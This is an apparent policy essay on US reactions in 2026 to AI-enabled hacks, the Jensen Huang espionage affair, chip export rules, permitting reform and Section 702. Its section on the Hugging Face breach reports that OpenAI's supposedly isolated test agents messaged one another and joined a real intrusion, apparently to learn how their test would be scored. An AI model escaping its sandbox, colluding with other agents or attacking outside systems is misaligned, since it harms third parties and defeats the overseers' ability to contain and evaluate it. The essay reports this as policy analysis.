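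Some commentary dropped these doubts. *Jensen Huang Is a White House Scandal*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, called the affair "a successful top-level espionage operation" by China, and only later wrote "assuming she was" a spy.

The agencies also tested the claim less than they had tested those about Iraq. In 2002 their analysts met, argued and recorded dissents, even if few people outside read them. In 2026 the National Security Council held no cabinet-level meeting on Huang and Nvidia, and officials did not formally debate their different readings before he lost his job. They did not share the intelligence reports with Congress either. Reuters' sources say this is part of a wider change in which officials circulate and challenge intelligence less than they used to.

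Political pressure could also have worked in Huang's favour. Trump asked Vice President JD Vance, Attorney General Todd Blanche and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whether Huang was under investigation and whether there was any threat to national security. Rubio, whose memorandum made the most serious allegation, took no part. Trump then phoned an Nvidia board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The board said that "input from senior levels" of the government had made it confident that Huang posed no security risk, but it named no officials and described no evidence.

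Only days earlier, Blanche had said that the Justice Department had reached "no conclusions" about who Alice Huang was. The two statements are compatible, because Jensen Huang could be harmless even if Alice Huang was a spy, and nobody has accused him of helping China illegally. But Trump plainly wanted a particular answer, and CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes his officials spending a weekend on strategy before the company received that answer.

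The case for the chip bills does not depend much on whether she was a spy. A former Commerce Department official told CNN that no intelligence operation was needed to get more chips sold to China, since Huang had been publicly arguing for that. The CIA's reporting focused on Megaspeed, and many officials thought the diversion of chips was a greater threat than the affair. Tracking chips would help against smugglers whether or not one of them reported to Beijing.

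### What chip controls would do about the hacks

Chip controls are a fairly good response to chip smuggling but a much weaker one to the Artex hacks. Even with export limits, attackers would still have the Chinese models they have already downloaded, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

The controls might help later. Chinese companies train their models on chips rented in Southeast Asia, so less computing power could mean weaker Chinese models for future attackers to download. This would work slowly, and only if hackers could not switch to other models. American officials have not shown how large the effect would be. Supporters had a better reason for the controls, keeping a lead over China in AI, which they had given for years before anyone released Artex.

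One argument against the rule is the strain it puts on other countries. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expected new projects in the region to be delayed by months, and said lenders had already put some Malaysian data-centre deals on hold. American-owned companies are exempt if they report their shipments, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. A Thai university that wants its own chips therefore faces more paperwork than an American cloud company that may rent to the same customers.

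### Permits for data centres

Trump's government wanted more data centres well before the shocks. In July 2025 he signed an order to speed up federal permits for them, and his AI Action Plan of the same month presented the effort as part of winning a global race.

The main measure on permits in late 2026 was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It sets deadlines for environmental reviews, limits most lawsuits over them to 150 days and makes it harder for a new administration to revoke a permit. It covers many kinds of projects, and developers of data centres and power plants would benefit. Senate negotiators had worked on it throughout the Congress that began in January 2025 and released a compromise text on 30 September, before the reports of Artex attacks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

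On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the bill. It passed the bill 63 to 32 ten days later, after the FBI had issued its warning about Artex. If the hacks had been driving the bill, support should have risen. The fall may reflect a dispute among senators over whether to allow more amendments, but nothing in the record suggests that the hacks helped the bill pass. The House voted on 1 December to send it to Trump, who had strongly supported it.

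Faster data-centre permits would not have stopped any of the break-ins, because the hackers got in through stolen credentials and weak software. Advocates can still point to Bessent's argument for keeping American laboratories ahead, since a lead requires computing power. Defenders might also use the extra capacity to find flaws sooner, which would be a reason to reserve some of it for that purpose.

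Public opinion also limits this agenda in a way it did not limit the war on terrorism. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November. Many winning candidates had promised to do something about data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which can regulate the centres.

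### Military AI and Section 702

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy in January 2026, about six months before Artex's release, so the later hacks did not prompt it. The strategy aimed to get new commercial models to military users within 30 days of their public release. If officials later cite China's hackers when asking for money or looser rules, Congress can check whether they had already asked for the same things in January.

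The strategy would have done little about the cause of the hacks. AI systems that search military software for flaws could make it safer, but adopting many new tools quickly also gives intruders more to attack. The strongest evidence from 2026 about hurried adoption, the near-boarding of a Chinese ship, supports slowing down. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, so Congress was not simply giving the Pentagon whatever it wanted. The war with Iran was a more immediate reason for the spending than the hacks were.

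Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act raises the same question about surveillance. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American communications companies, without a warrant for each target. Congress renewed it in April 2024 for only two years, so officials would have needed to seek another renewal in 2026 regardless of what happened to the CIA's computers. For years they had cited foreign hackers as a reason to keep it.

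That reason has some merit, because a foreign hacker who uses American email or cloud services can leave traces that the agencies may collect under Section 702. Those traces could help identify who broke into the three agencies, which was still uncertain in December, but collecting them would not have fixed the flaws the intruders used.

The main dispute over Section 702 is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's name. It does not need one now, and an amendment to require one failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Officials say these searches help them find and warn the victims of a hack. Someone who cites Artex to renew the law is making a reasonable argument about foreign targets, but to oppose the warrant requirement they also need to show that it would prevent officials from warning victims.

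### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). Clayton was already responsible for telling the president and Congress about threats to the country, including from foreign AI.

Combining the jobs has advantages. An official who could see both the companies' records and the agencies' evidence about foreign programmes could notice, for example, that a foreign group was using a weakness an American laboratory had already found. In an emergency he would not have to persuade another department to share what it knew. Congress would have one person to question.

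The danger is that an official who promotes a policy also approves the assessments that justify it. Rovner's account of Bush and Blair in 2002 suggests how this can happen. If Clayton publicly commits to racing China, or to restraining American companies, his analysts will know without any order from him which findings would embarrass him.

Rubio's memorandum shows the problem more clearly than anything Clayton has done. A policymaker with strong views on China wrote the assessment that did the most damage, and the specialists appear to have been more cautious. Clayton said it was unclear whether Alice Huang was an asset. His staff had doubts, so he was probably reporting the evidence fairly, but the answer also suited a president who wanted Huang back. When one official holds both posts, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the evidence or the president's wishes shaped the answer.

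On 18 November Clayton told a House committee that a series of recent outages, including one that grounded flights nationwide, was not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. He said institutions were taking systems offline to repair and upgrade them. Within days the press reported a breach of a network that the CIA and Clayton's office used. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*, no public evidence connects that breach with the outages, so the breach did not prove him wrong. But he was assessing a threat, defending the government's handling of it and running one of the offices that intruders had entered. Trump could keep most of the benefits of coordination by giving the AI post to someone who receives intelligence but has no authority over the people who write it.

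### A breach with no foreign culprit

In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. In August METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

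No foreign government was involved, and OpenAI had the records to show it. If OpenAI had kept poor logs or kept quiet, investigators would have faced a large, well-coordinated intrusion of unknown origin, and a foreign state would have been an obvious suspect.

The response came mostly from the companies. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and in September called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Axios and Reuters. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed the next day that it was investigating AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic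 over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The accord addresses the cause better than the chip rule addresses hacking. An auditor who checks whether test agents are really isolated might have caught the fault at OpenAI. But unlike the chip rule, the accord is not legally binding.

One explanation is that a foreign opponent makes binding rules easier to pass, but the comparison is too loose to prove it. The Commerce Department already had legal power over chips and was preparing a rule, while no agency had similar power over laboratories. Trump also opposed regulating the laboratories, citing competition with China. In the Hugging Face case, China was therefore used as an argument against a response, although nobody could accuse it of the attack.

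### Trump's part

Trump did little of what the comparison with Iraq would suggest. He played down the Artex hacks. His government let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and in May the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, according to a Reuters report cited in National Herald's *The Jensen Huang file*. The New York Times reported that officials had told him about Alice Huang the previous autumn and again that May, just before Jensen Huang flew with him to Beijing. Trump denies that they told him in May.

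Trump was reluctant because he was seeking agreements with Xi Jinping and because Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its shares rose more than 30 percent on the day Huang returned. His reluctance weakens the prediction that a White House would exploit an AI attack to restrict China, but it does not refute the broader argument, because other people pursued that aim. The chip rule appeared on the day Trump left for Beijing, and the Commerce Department wrote it at the direction of Bessent's Treasury and Rubio's National Security Council, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). An analyst told CNA that the rule might also give Trump something to bargain with, so he may not have minded it.

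Congress had more room to act than in 2002, when members of both parties were deciding whether to follow a popular president into war. In 2026, supporters of the chip bills were trying to constrain the president. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out that Trump wanted the defence bill for its military spending and the war with Iran, so he would have to accept almost anything in it. That makes the defence bill a good way to pass a measure the president dislikes, but members vote on chip controls as part of a very large package, with little time to ask how each control would have affected Megaspeed or the hackers.
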